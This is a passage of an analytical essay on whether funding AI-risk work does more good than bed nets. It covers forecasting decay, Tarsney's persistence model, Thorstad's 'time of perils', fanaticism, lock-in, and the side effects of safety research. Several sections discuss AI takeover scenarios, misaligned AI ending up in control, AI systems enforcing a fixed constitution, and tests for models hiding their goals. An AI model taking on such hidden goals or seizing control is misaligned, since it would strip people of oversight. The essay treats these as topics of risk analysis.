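Medical researchers avoid this problem by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, but anyone studying AI catastrophe has only one world to observe.

Conditional questions get closer to what donors want to know. Forecasters could be asked how likely a serious AI accident is if a country passes a strict safety law, and how likely if it doesn't. The difference between the two answers still isn't the law's effect, because countries may pass such laws when their AI industry is growing dangerous. Accidents could then be more common where the law exists, even though it prevents some. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats conditional and causal forecasts as two of the main unsolved problems for AI forecasting systems. These systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary short-range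 questions. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before that article, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts consulted expected gradual improvement. A funder can therefore already get cheap, good forecasts of events, but will probably have to wait longer for good forecasts of what its grants would change.

The long-range studies score few or no forecasts of effects. Tetlock's questions were all about what would happen, and Mullins excluded causal forecasts from scoring. The specialist who was right about North Korea also thought that Israel and the United States wouldn't make it easy for Middle Eastern countries to build a bomb. None of the countries named had declared a weapon by 2022, but the scores don't measure how much Israel and the United States contributed to that.

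In work on development trials, Bernard scored predictions of programmes' effects, but the predictions came from a statistical method and none was about AI.

### From decades to centuries

Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead. Anyone who relies on such forecasts has to assume that skill at forecasting years or decades ahead extends to these longer periods.

According to Tetlock and colleagues, optimists argue that a forecaster's good record deserves some weight, because ignoring it would require certainty that some abrupt change had made everything the forecaster knew worthless. The study's data also suggest that people who do better in the first few years lose accuracy more slowly afterwards. An AI-first donor can add that most of the forecasting needed covers decades. If a catastrophe threatens before 2050, the donor has to judge only how a grant affects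 that danger and how long the benefit of surviving it would last.

Sceptics reply that tiny differences in the present can grow into enormous ones later, as they do in the weather, so forecasting skill can't make up for imprecise measurements of the present. Tarsney also finds it hard to name anyone who predicted the effects of their actions centuries ahead, though he allows that the founders of some family fortunes may have done better than chance.

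The evidence is a little discouraging for optimists about long-range forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on the risks by 2100. Tetlock's nuclear specialists had a better record than the generalists but gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within a century, 40% compared with 42%. Nobody can score the long-range answers yet, so neither result proves that short-run skill is useless at long range. But a donor can't choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction from AI and the experts' 3% by asking who has been more accurate so far.

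Calibration is also the easier part of forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. Someone who said 12% for every country on Tetlock's 25-year nuclear list would have been perfectly calibrated while giving Pakistan the same probability as Sweden. The border specialists were as well calibrated as the nuclear specialists, but much worse at separating the cases that changed from those that didn't. A donor choosing between grants needs to be able to separate cases, and could lose that ability over a long horizon while staying well calibrated.

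A 2025 essay, *When Decay Meets Stakes*, proposes measuring how fast skill fades instead of arguing about it. Its author assumes that the trust we should place in a forecast *h* years ahead is e^(−kh), where *k* is the rate of decay. If the value at stake grows by a rate *g* each year, the two together give e^((g − k)h), so distant effects gain importance when *g* is larger than *k* and lose it when *g* is smaller. With *g* at 3% and *k* at 2%, effects 100 years ahead count 2.7 times as much as effects today. With *k* at 5%, they count 0.14 times as much. To find *k*, the author suggests three steps:

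1. Forecasters make public, scored predictions about near-term events that could plausibly affect the long run, such as whether countries adopt a biosecurity standard.
2. Researchers link these into chains. If enough countries adopt the standard by 2030, for instance, how many laboratories will report their accidents by 2035? The fall in accuracy from one link to the next gives an estimate of *k*.
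3. Where nobody can check the final outcome, funders back only work that has passed the first two steps and looks good on several moral views, and they set a date to review it.

Ritwika Nandi objected that uncertainty compounds along a chain. With 80% confidence in each of five links, confidence in the whole chain is only 33%, so any long-term plan would fail the test. The author replied that links often share causes, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure. This reply is correct but limited. If the same few causes decided all five links, the figure could be close to 80%.

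Even with this reply, the chain has a weakness, because scoring each link shows whether laboratories report more accidents after countries adopt a standard, but not whether the standard caused the increase. A funder could partly fix this by randomly choosing which of several willing countries to help first and comparing them with the rest. The last link, from better reporting to the survival of civilisation, would still be unscored.

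Near-term scores also can't show the shape of the decline. Bernard's weights fall as 1/(1 + t/62), while an exponential curve that starts falling at the same rate is e^(−t/62). After ten years the two curves give weights of 86% and 85%, too close to tell apart with any realistic set of forecasts. After 1,000 years they give about 6% and 0.00001%.

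## How long the effects of an intervention last

Later events can end an intervention's benefit even if the forecast behind it was correct. If an AI grant prevents a catastrophe in 2040 and a pandemic kills everyone in 2090, the grant's benefit lasts 50 years, however large the future could have been. Tarsney built a model to estimate how much such events reduce the value of longtermist work.

### Tarsney's model

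Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. The benchmark is public health work in poor countries, which he expects to produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The longtermist option is research to reduce existential risk, for example from pandemics. He counts only its benefits more than 1,000 years from now, and only those that come from making it more likely that an intelligent civilisation still exists then.

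Tarsney estimates that change in probability by imagining all of humanity working only on survival for a thousand years. He guesses that this would raise the chance of surviving those years by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney thinks this figure is almost certainly far too low, and he chose it to make the case for longtermism harder. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI work is 500,000 times as high.

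Later events can cancel a grant's effect in two ways. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another species or an alien civilisation could have taken its place anyway. After the first such event, the world is the same as it would have been without the grant. If these events happen at a yearly rate *r*, the chance that the effect lasts *t* years is e^(−rt).

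In the steady-state version of the model, people stay on Earth and civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, roughly as it does now. The expected value of the grant is then approximately

p × v / r

where *p* is the change in probability and *v* is the yearly value. With Tarsney's numbers, *p* × *v* is 0.00012 healthy years for each year the difference lasts. To match the benchmark's 10,000, it has to last 83 million years on average, so *r* must be below 0.000000012. Even if nothing ever cancelled the difference, the grant would do only six times as much good as the benchmark before the Earth became uninhabitable, which Tarsney puts 500 million years away.

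In the cubic-growth version, people start to settle other stars in about the year 3022 and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, which makes the expected value roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, where *r* is the annual rate of cancelling events. Cutting *r* to a tenth can therefore make the grant 10,000 times as valuable. The longtermist option has the higher expected value if *r* is below 0.000135, or about one cancelling event every 7,400 years. Tarsney keeps this threshold in the published version of the paper.

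| Average time between cancelling events | Steady state, compared with the benchmark | Cubic growth, compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000012 times | 0.0000012 times |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 times | 3.3 times |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 times | 33,000 times |
| 1 million years | 0.012 times | 47 million times |
| 100 million years | 1.2 times | 450 billion times |

The steady-state result depends heavily on the pessimistic value of *p*. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure, the grant beats the benchmark if *r* is below 0.006 a year, or about a 45% risk per century. A donor who accepts their figure therefore doesn't need to assume space settlement to prefer AI work to public health.

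In a 2022 critique of the paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that it counts cancelling events only after the first thousand years. A sceptic about persistence will doubt that the effect lasts even that long. Tarsney can reply that *p* already covers this period, because *p* is the change in the chance of reaching the year 3022. But Greaves and MacAskill's figure is for a catastrophe within the next century. If each of the following nine centuries carries a 20% risk, only 13% of the benefit remains by 3022.

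In the model, a lasting effect also requires that the world would have stayed in the alternative state without the intervention. If a second laboratory would have found the same safety technique two years later, the first has made only a two-year difference, unless the catastrophe would have come within those two years. Tarsney expects *r* to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, since later people can undo a reform or achieve it without the donor's help. A higher *r* lowers the expected long-run value of much AI governance work, unless AI itself makes institutions last longer.

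### Why uncertainty favours the longtermist option

Nobody knows what *r* is. Tarsney thinks it is probably below 0.01 a year, but sees no clear reason to rule out values so small that nothing would cancel the difference for trillions of years.

When a donor averages the expected length of the future over this uncertainty, the low estimates of risk contribute most to the result. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, mentions the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. The expected future is 1,000 years at 0.1% and 10,000 years at 0.01%, so someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years. Averaging the rates first, to get 0.055%, would give only about 1,800 years.

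The effect is much stronger under cubic growth. Tarsney assigns a probability of one in a thousand to space settlement and, if it happens, one in a thousand to an *r* of one in a million or less. He considers lower probabilities overconfident. This gives a one-in-a-million chance that both assumptions hold, in which case the longtermist option is 47 million times as good as the benchmark. That possibility alone contributes 47 times the benchmark's value to the option's expected value. If he adds a one-in-a-million chance that each star powers computers running 10²⁵ happy simulated minds, the option's expected value is more than 100 billion times the benchmark's.

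This calculation leaves out futures that are just as large but terrible. Friedman and colleagues point out that settlers might take factory farming with them, or run simulated minds that suffer. Tarsney assumes that, apart from the best scenario, the average settled star is at least not bad. On his numbers, if there were about a one in three quadrillion chance that the simulated minds are as miserable as he imagines them happy, it would cancel the value of ordinary settlement. Friedman and colleagues still expect the good futures to outweigh the bad ones, and don't think the omission changes Tarsney's result.

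### Fanaticism

Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives his challenge for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but that this conclusion may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical value. Letting such probabilities outweigh any certain good is called fanaticism.

He suggests a rough test for it, in which we list each option's possible results from worst to best, remove the same small amount of probability from both ends, and see how much we must remove before a different option wins. In his example, removing 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough. For someone who thinks that $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten million, and that all the favourable assumptions about space are more likely than not, the amount might have to be 10⁻⁸ or more.

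The usual objection to fanaticism is that it commits people to absurd choices, such as paying Pascal's mugger. Many religions promise infinite reward or punishment, so a fanatic should apparently spend everything on promoting the most plausible one, or on preventing births so that fewer people end up in hell. Friedman and colleagues object that Tarsney lets tiny chances of simulated minds dominate his calculation but ignores tiny chances of gods and muggers, which would then dominate it instead. If he excludes possibilities stranger than some level, he needs a reason for choosing that level.

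The case for accepting fanaticism is that it is hard to avoid. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or save 10,000 with a probability of 99%. Nearly everyone would take the second option. A gamble that would save ten times as many people again, with 99% of the previous probability, also seems better, and so does the next such gamble. After 2,000 of these trades, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 540 million. To avoid that result, the donor has to refuse a trade that multiplies the number of people saved by ten and lowers the probability by only 1%.

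Someone who ignores probabilities below some threshold will refuse one, but this rule can permit serious harm when many people follow it. If the threshold is one in a million, ten million people may each impose a one-in-two-million risk of death on a stranger and ignore it, although together they will kill about five people. Tarsney says there is no consensus on a better rule. His own proposal sometimes allows people to ignore small probabilities, but less often the more uncertain they are about how much value the rest of the universe contains. He thinks this uncertainty is probably great enough that even an opponent of fanaticism must put existential risk first when expected value favours it, though he calls cases like his example borderline.

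AI risk differs from the mugger's threat because the catastrophe itself isn't improbable. The median AI researcher puts its probability at 5%. If $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, the donor's $10 million has a one-in-200,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A voter's chance of deciding a national election is also small, and few people call voting fanatical. A thousand such donors could lower the risk by up to half a percentage point, whereas a thousand people who pay muggers will almost certainly achieve nothing. The comparison with voting seems right for judging a movement's choice, since a movement decides for many donors at once. It is less helpful for a donor who minds that they will probably achieve nothing personally.

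The donor's effect may also be more gradual than these figures suggest. Friedman and colleagues argue that alignment could come in degrees, so that a slightly better-aligned system would produce a slightly better future. A grant that helped improve alignment would then do some good in many possible futures, instead of all its good in one.

They also quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who doubts that longtermists are really asking for $30 million to make the apocalypse 0.0001% less likely, because nobody can calculate such small numbers reliably and the money should achieve much more. Even that reduction would be nearly two million times larger per dollar than Tarsney's deliberately low estimate. So AI work need not be a fanatical gamble if its advantage doesn't depend on the size of an improbable future. It does depend on that under Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future people,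 but their restricted estimate requires only a civilisation of today's size that lasts about a million years.

### High risk means a short future

Whether a million years is plausible depends on the risks that remain after AI. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the present is very dangerous should usually care less about preventing any one catastrophe, because another will probably follow.

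In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. At 20% per century, the expected time until extinction is 1/0.2, or five centuries. Thorstad counts only the centuries that humanity completes, which gives

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 centuries

If someone removed all the risk from this century and none from later ones, the sum would become 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or 5. Complete safety for a hundred years is worth one extra century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century. The same would be true if the risk were 2% instead of 20%.

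If a grant lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism reduces its value. The next table applies this to Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, in which ten billion people live in each century and $100 of AI work lowers the risk by one in a trillion.

| Risk in every century | Expected centuries until extinction | Lives saved per $100 of AI work | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|
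| 20% | 5 | 0.05 | 2 times |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 40 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 400 times |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 | 4,000 times |

The first row is a little unfair to AI work because Greaves and MacAskill assumed an AI risk of only 0.1%, and a pessimist will think there is more risk to remove. If AI accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points, and $1 billion removes a hundredth of that, AI work is about 100 times as good as nets. The growth in AI funding since they made their guess could divide this by about 33, leaving AI work three times as good. It would still be the better use of the next dollar, but in the simple model of two causes it would need to be 190 times as good to receive nearly all the money.

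*High risk, low reward* also tests whether several changes in assumptions would restore the astronomical figures. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 4.5 times the value of the current century. Under cubic growth, it is worth about 60 times. If value stays constant, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which no known intervention could do, is worth only five-ninths of a century's value.

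The only change that helps enough is to assume that the risk is high now but soon falls to almost nothing, so that surviving the present opens up a very long future. Many longtermists believe this and call the present the time of perils. The table gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% until the danger ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
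|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

For the effects of reducing risk now to last, the danger must end soon and the later risk must be tiny. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how that would happen or why it would lower the risk a thousandfold. Colonies on Mars would protect people against asteroids, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes this century at one in 10,000. An AI that had conquered the Earth could probably reach Mars.

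The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. In his model, consumption causes the danger and safety spending reduces it. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology, and that safety research can create risks of its own. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards the Earth. Countries also underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

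These replies show that nobody should be confident that the danger will end soon, but a donor who maximises expected value doesn't need to be. Suppose the donor gives a 1% probability to the best case in the table, a danger that lasts two centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever. Removing a tenth of today's risk is then worth 1.7 centuries instead of 0.1. AI's lead over nets rises from threefold to about fiftyfold, and a probability of roughly 4% would make it 190-fold. Those probabilities are small but not minute, so this defence of AI's priority isn't fanatical, but it depends heavily on a few percentage points that nobody knows how to estimate.

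### How long institutions and values have lasted

History gives some evidence about persistence, and most of it suggests that lasting effects are hard to achieve. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) reviews why governments have failed to last. The Nazis planned a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years. The Aztec empire stood for about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. In Tarsney's steady-state model, if an event that cancels the intervention's effects comes once a century, the longtermist option is worth only 0.6 times the benchmark even with Greaves and MacAskill's high value of *p*, and few reforms matter as much as the survival of civilisation.

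Whether this turnover will continue depends partly on its causes. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, so rivals and rebellions must remove most dictators before they die of old age. Technology changes values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

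Some effects have lasted much longer. The people who wrote the Bible still influence how others live, and *AGI and Lock-in* attributes this partly to writing. But a text preserves only what its writers thought to include, and nobody can ask them about a new dilemma. Surviving traditions are also a biased sample, because people remember the religions that lasted and forget most of those that didn't. And the fact that a tradition lasted doesn't show that its founders could have foreseen its effects.

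### Could AI make a difference permanent?

One argument for a time of perils is that advanced AI might itself end the danger, perhaps by putting one body in control of the world. Thorstad sets this argument aside because it would take too long to discuss. Karnofsky relied on a similar idea, lock-in, when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. Lock-in means that societies stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed it among the weakest parts of his case. He had little to support it beyond informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

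Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman have since developed the argument in detail. They claim that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. MacAskill summarises how this could work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025):

1. A dominant government, company or alliance trains an AI system to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it.
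2. It gives that system authority over every police and military AI, including the power to stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American one.

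Each step removes a cause of past instability. The enforcers don't die or rebel, and no outside power is strong enough to invade. Computers can also correct errors in stored data by comparing many copies, so random damage would almost never change the constitution.

MacAskill adds that rulers could live indefinitely. They could also design later generations to share their values, so that nobody would want to rebel and surveillance would be unnecessary. He argues that a history of constant change doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. He expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century.

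*AGI and Lock-in* makes its most confident case for a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, since such a civilisation could stop changing. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an AI's values can be kept fixed while it learns. The paper's authors suggest testing and resetting the systems often and, if necessary, forbidding research in philosophy or technology that might change the systems' views. They give at least a 20% probability that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it doesn't meet aliens.

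All this concerns what would be feasible. People might refuse to build an institution they couldn't later change, and the authors accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to build one. They reply that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, societies will eventually end up in one. That is a good argument that lock-in will happen at some point, but a weaker argument that it will happen soon enough for today's grants to affect it.

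Lock-in also requires people to solve at least an easy version of the alignment problem. If they never do, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in control, which could be just as permanent. Either outcome would lower Tarsney's *r* and make what happens before it matter more. But a locked-in dictatorship might face almost no risk of extinction, and nobody should want to prolong it, so the long futures in Thorstad's table are worth reaching only if the institution that ends the danger is a good one.

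Preventing an AI takeover also differs from the example in Tarsney's model, where the grant makes it more likely that some intelligent civilisation exists. After a takeover, one would probably still exist, run by AI. Similarly, MacAskill thinks that if humans went extinct, another species would more likely than not eventually rebuild civilisation, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If these replacements were as good as humans, preventing extinction could be worth about 75% less than it seems.

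An AI that had taken over would leave less room for replacements, so the effect of stopping it could last longer. But the value of preventing a takeover depends on how much worse a civilisation run by AI would be than one run by people. If the AI civilisation were 90% as good, preventing a takeover would do a tenth as much long-run good as preventing an empty universe. MacAskill thinks most readers will judge the AI civilisation worse, but he sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to judge, say, whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

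## Whether AI work can be known to help and not harm

A grant meant to prevent an AI takeover could instead make one more likely, and lock-in would make the harm last as long as the benefit would have. The grant could also work as intended but protect a future that turns out worse than the alternative. A donor who puts AI first therefore needs some confidence both that the work lowers the risk of takeover and that lowering it makes the future better.

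Doubts about these two things multiply. Suppose a grant lowers the risk with probability q and otherwise raises it by as much, while the future it protects is good with probability g and otherwise equally bad. If the two are independent, the grant keeps this share of its face value:

(2q − 1) × (2g − 1)

A donor who is 90% sure of both keeps 64% of the value, one who is 60% sure keeps 4%, and one who is 50% sure of either keeps none. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, 4% of the value is still 4 lives per $100, or 160 times as many as bed nets save. If growth in AI funding has cut returns 33-fold, it is about 5 times as many.

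### Warnings and the race they warned about

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to take the dangers of superintelligent AI seriously. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, he also helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, to their first funder, and Sam Altman has called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman did not take the warnings as Yudkowsky meant them. *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* (Wright, 2026) reports that shortly before Altman co-founded OpenAI, he said AI could lead to the end of the world.

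Fear of AI in the wrong hands was another motive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write *AI 2027*, says that Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever started OpenAI because they didn't trust DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, with the power that AGI would bring (Windows Central). Emails from a later lawsuit show the founders worrying that Hassabis could become a dictator. The company they started as a counterweight to DeepMind became its competitor. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, left in late 2024 and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He said that no lab knows how to align such a system and that racing makes it less likely that anyone will find out in time (Fortune, 2025).

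Anthropic's history is similar. Reporter.gr's *AI*, drawing on the Washington Post, says researchers with ties to the AI safety movement founded both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jacob Coxon spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from most of its data. He started at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic, which he considered more careful, and resigned in September. In Diena.lt's *DI tyrėjas*, he says neither company behaves responsibly. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have helped it recruit people like him, whose job was to make models more capable.

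Working at an AI company also has benefits, because an insider's criticism can have much more effect than the same criticism from an outsider. In 2022 Evan Hubinger, then at a little-known non-profit, warned that AI might kill people if it thought it could, and hardly anyone noticed. When he gave a similar warning this September, he was leading a team at Anthropic. According to Reporter.gr, the warning was viewed tens of millions of times, and state and federal legislators repeated it. Diena.lt reports that Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for making a superhuman system obey its makers, though he thinks current models pose little danger.

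Weighing these effects requires knowing what would have happened if the safety movement had kept quiet. Other people might have built the same systems a year or two later, with fewer safety researchers and no public debate. Or the delay might have been longer, and the companies that now compete might never have existed. A remark by Altman is weak evidence of how much Yudkowsky sped up AI development. Still, the companies through which the movement could do harm already exist, while most of the hoped-for benefit depends on the movement preventing a disaster, which it has yet to do.

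Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told the Washington Post that the movement had shown remarkable foresight about the technology. But donors need to foresee the effects of warnings like the movement's, and people could foresee the technology without being able to do that.

### Safety research that improves the product

Alignment research can speed up AI development even when it doesn't change who builds AI. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to make AI do what people want. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, whose success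 brought money and rivals into the industry.

If a technique makes AI safer but also brings AGI closer, whether it does good overall depends on how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe and how much the lost preparation time would have lowered it. Nobody has measured either amount. Suppose the technique lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If each extra year of preparation would have lowered it by 1 point, the technique does good overall only if it brings AGI forward by less than a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If a year of preparation would have lowered the risk by only 0.1 points, the technique could bring AGI forward by almost a year and still do good overall.

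A test for whether a model hides its goals adds little to the product, so it needs to do less good than some other research to make up for speeding up AI development. But a company that trusts the test may release its models sooner, and the test could be wrong.

### Pausing and racing

Slowing AI down would avoid the trade-off between safety and speed. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk now back calls for a slowdown, and suggests that their reasons may be self-serving. A slowdown that kept every company in its present place would benefit the leading companies, which is a reason to look closely at the terms but doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake.

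A pause has downsides even if everyone obeys it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the pause still saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk that everyone dies by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If future generations count too, the required reduction is far smaller. But if the systems it stops would have been harmless, a pause delays medical research and economic growth without making anyone safer. It could also raise the risk, for instance if only careful developers stop and careless ones take the lead.

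Others recommend the opposite policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead to AGI. Around then, many people who worried about AI risk also became more open to nationalising American AGI projects to stay ahead of China. If China lacks the computing power to get there first, nationalisation might mainly make it easier for a few people to seize power with AI.

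These strategies can't all be right. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that donating to OpenAI when it was still a charity and donating to lobbyists for a pause could both have been mistakes, but were unlikely both to have been good ideas. A donor may be certain that AI matters more than anything else and still think racing and pausing are equally likely to be the right policy. If each would do as much harm when wrong as good when right, that donor should expect no net benefit from funding either. A movement that funds both equally may achieve very little with its money, whichever is right.

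Some projects look useful under either policy. A country that races and a country that pauses would both want to know what the newest models can do and how to shut one down in an emergency. The conflict is therefore a better argument against particular grants than against AI work in general. Still, a donor can't conclude that a grant is valuable just because AI is important.

### What near-term results can show

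Some effects of safety work show up within months. Suppose a lab removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training to limit misuse, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of the 90% it would have scored otherwise. The method has worked, at least a little. But if the lab's previous model scored only 30%, the removal has prevented just a sixth of the new model's gain.

The score doesn't show whether there will be fewer attacks. Attackers can use another model, or try to retrain this one if the lab publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). People who search their own software for flaws lose some of the same help. If the removal made the lab more willing to publish such a strong model, it could improve the score but raise the total risk.

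A funder could investigate some of this, for example by counting attacks that used the model or checking whether other labs had copied the method. This evidence is useful because it would at least expose a method that fails at its immediate task. But inferring the method's effect on the world in 2200 requires further steps that no test covers.

### Have altruists' judgements really reversed?

DiGiovanni's unawareness argument rests partly on history. If altruists keep finding considerations that make apparently good projects look bad, they should expect to find more. In July 2026 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked him for the clearest example of people who were confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad.

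His example was campaigns against eating beef. They seem to help animals, but many people who give up beef eat chicken instead, and it takes about a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one cow. Someone who cares about animal suffering could go from thinking such a campaign is clearly good to thinking it is clearly bad.

He had no equally clear example from AI, which he said was to be expected because people who try to shape the far future seldom start with narrow estimates. He thinks a weaker reversal also counts. If a new consideration moves someone from a very uncertain yes to a very uncertain no, their first answer wasn't robust. His AI example is the early campaign to raise awareness of AGI risk. It presumably looked like a safe bet, but it may have helped people found AGI labs and added to hype about AGI. It also put ideas about misaligned AI into the text that models now learn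 from.

The questioner replied that people had known about most of these risks but misjudged how large they were. Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger that drawing attention to something leads people to misuse it. At a conference in 2015, someone had told the questioner that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, did more harm than good for this reason. People had also long known about the chicken problem, which the questioner thought they had first read about in a 2007 essay. In the questioner's experience, effective altruists used to talk a lot about finding an unknown "Cause X", but today they mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016.

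DiGiovanni answered that people can know of a risk in general terms without knowing enough to weigh it. He argued that they gave attention hazards too little weight because they hadn't pictured the specific ways a warning could backfire, which he counts as a form of unawareness.

Another participant thought the movement was too young to be a fair test and suggested looking back a thousand years. The alchemists who developed gunpowder hoped for eternal life and could not have imagined modern war. Greaves and MacAskill give a similar example, in which would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and overlook the value of science. The questioner found such cases less convincing than they first appear, because research on historical persistence usually finds weaker effects than people imagine. But the questioner accepted that a lack of past reversals doesn't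 rule out future ones.

The gunpowder example shows that people can miss an enormous consequence. It is weaker evidence of a reversal, because the alchemists weren't trying to compare total consequences, someone else might soon have made the same discovery, and nobody has worked out whether gunpowder did more harm than good.

The questioner seems right that most of the recent cases involve known risks, but that should do little to reassure a donor who puts AI first. If the early warnings did more harm than good, their supporters were wrong about whether the warnings would help, even though the main danger had already been identified. A donor who relies on judgements like theirs should lower q whether the mistake came from ignorance of a risk or from bad estimation. The distinction matters more for deciding what to do next, since people can learn to estimate a known risk better. DiGiovanni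 suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where game-changing considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which methods still work well. He accepts that part of the disagreement reflects different intuitions about how to extrapolate from past discoveries.

He also faced a question about whether research could ever remove this ignorance. We may lack a good theory of how movements affect the technologies they try to shape, which more study could provide. Or we may be unable to test any such theory, because nobody can observe the far future. Or no theory may include the effects that matter most. More research on AI strategy would help a great deal with the first problem and much less with the others.

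### Whether a safer future is a better one

Greaves and MacAskill's figures treat each future life as a benefit. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, examines what happens to such figures if we don't know whether the future will contain more good lives or more bad ones. Its starting point is that forecasts in many fields become unreliable within decades, while the astronomical estimates assume that lives will on average go well for 100 million years or longer. It adds the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can forecast the course of history, because it depends heavily on future discoveries, which nobody can know today.

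The preprint distinguishes a strong and a weak form of ignorance about whether the distant future will be good. In the strong form, we know nothing, so every utopia has an equally plausible dystopia and the future's expected value is zero. In the weak form, we know a little, but our ignorance should still change the calculation.

To see what the strong form implies, the preprint takes a 2017 estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie for biological catastrophes. Like Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figure, it assumes that $250 billion spent on health systems removes 1% of the risk. The cost of each year of life saved is

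cost ÷ (expected catastrophes × life-years lost in each × share of the risk removed)

With 10¹⁶ life-years at stake, saving a year of life costs less than $100 on five of their six estimates, and GiveWell's top charities need roughly $100 to do the same. The strong form counts only the 8 billion people alive today, at 50 years each, which leaves 4 × 10¹¹ life-years, a 25,000th of the original number. The spending then matches the charities on only one of the six estimates, and saving a year of life often costs more than ten times as much. When only people alive today count, AI work is about a third as good as bed nets on Greaves and MacAskill's inputs.

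For the weak form, the preprint imagines 100 possible futures. In the first, every life is worth living. In the next, 99% are and 1% are worse than nothing, and so on until every life is bad. At first all the futures are equally likely. Probability then moves from the worse half to the better half, spread evenly within each. If the better half has a total probability of g and N lives are at stake, the future is worth approximately

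N × (2g − 1) / 2

The model divides by two because even the better half includes many mixed futures. In this model, the biological spending beats the charities on four of the six estimates once g reaches 50.1%. The next table applies the model to AI work, using the restricted estimate, and adds the lives of people alive today.

| Probability of a mostly good future | AI work compared with nets | If returns have fallen 33-fold |
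|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 times | 0.01 times |
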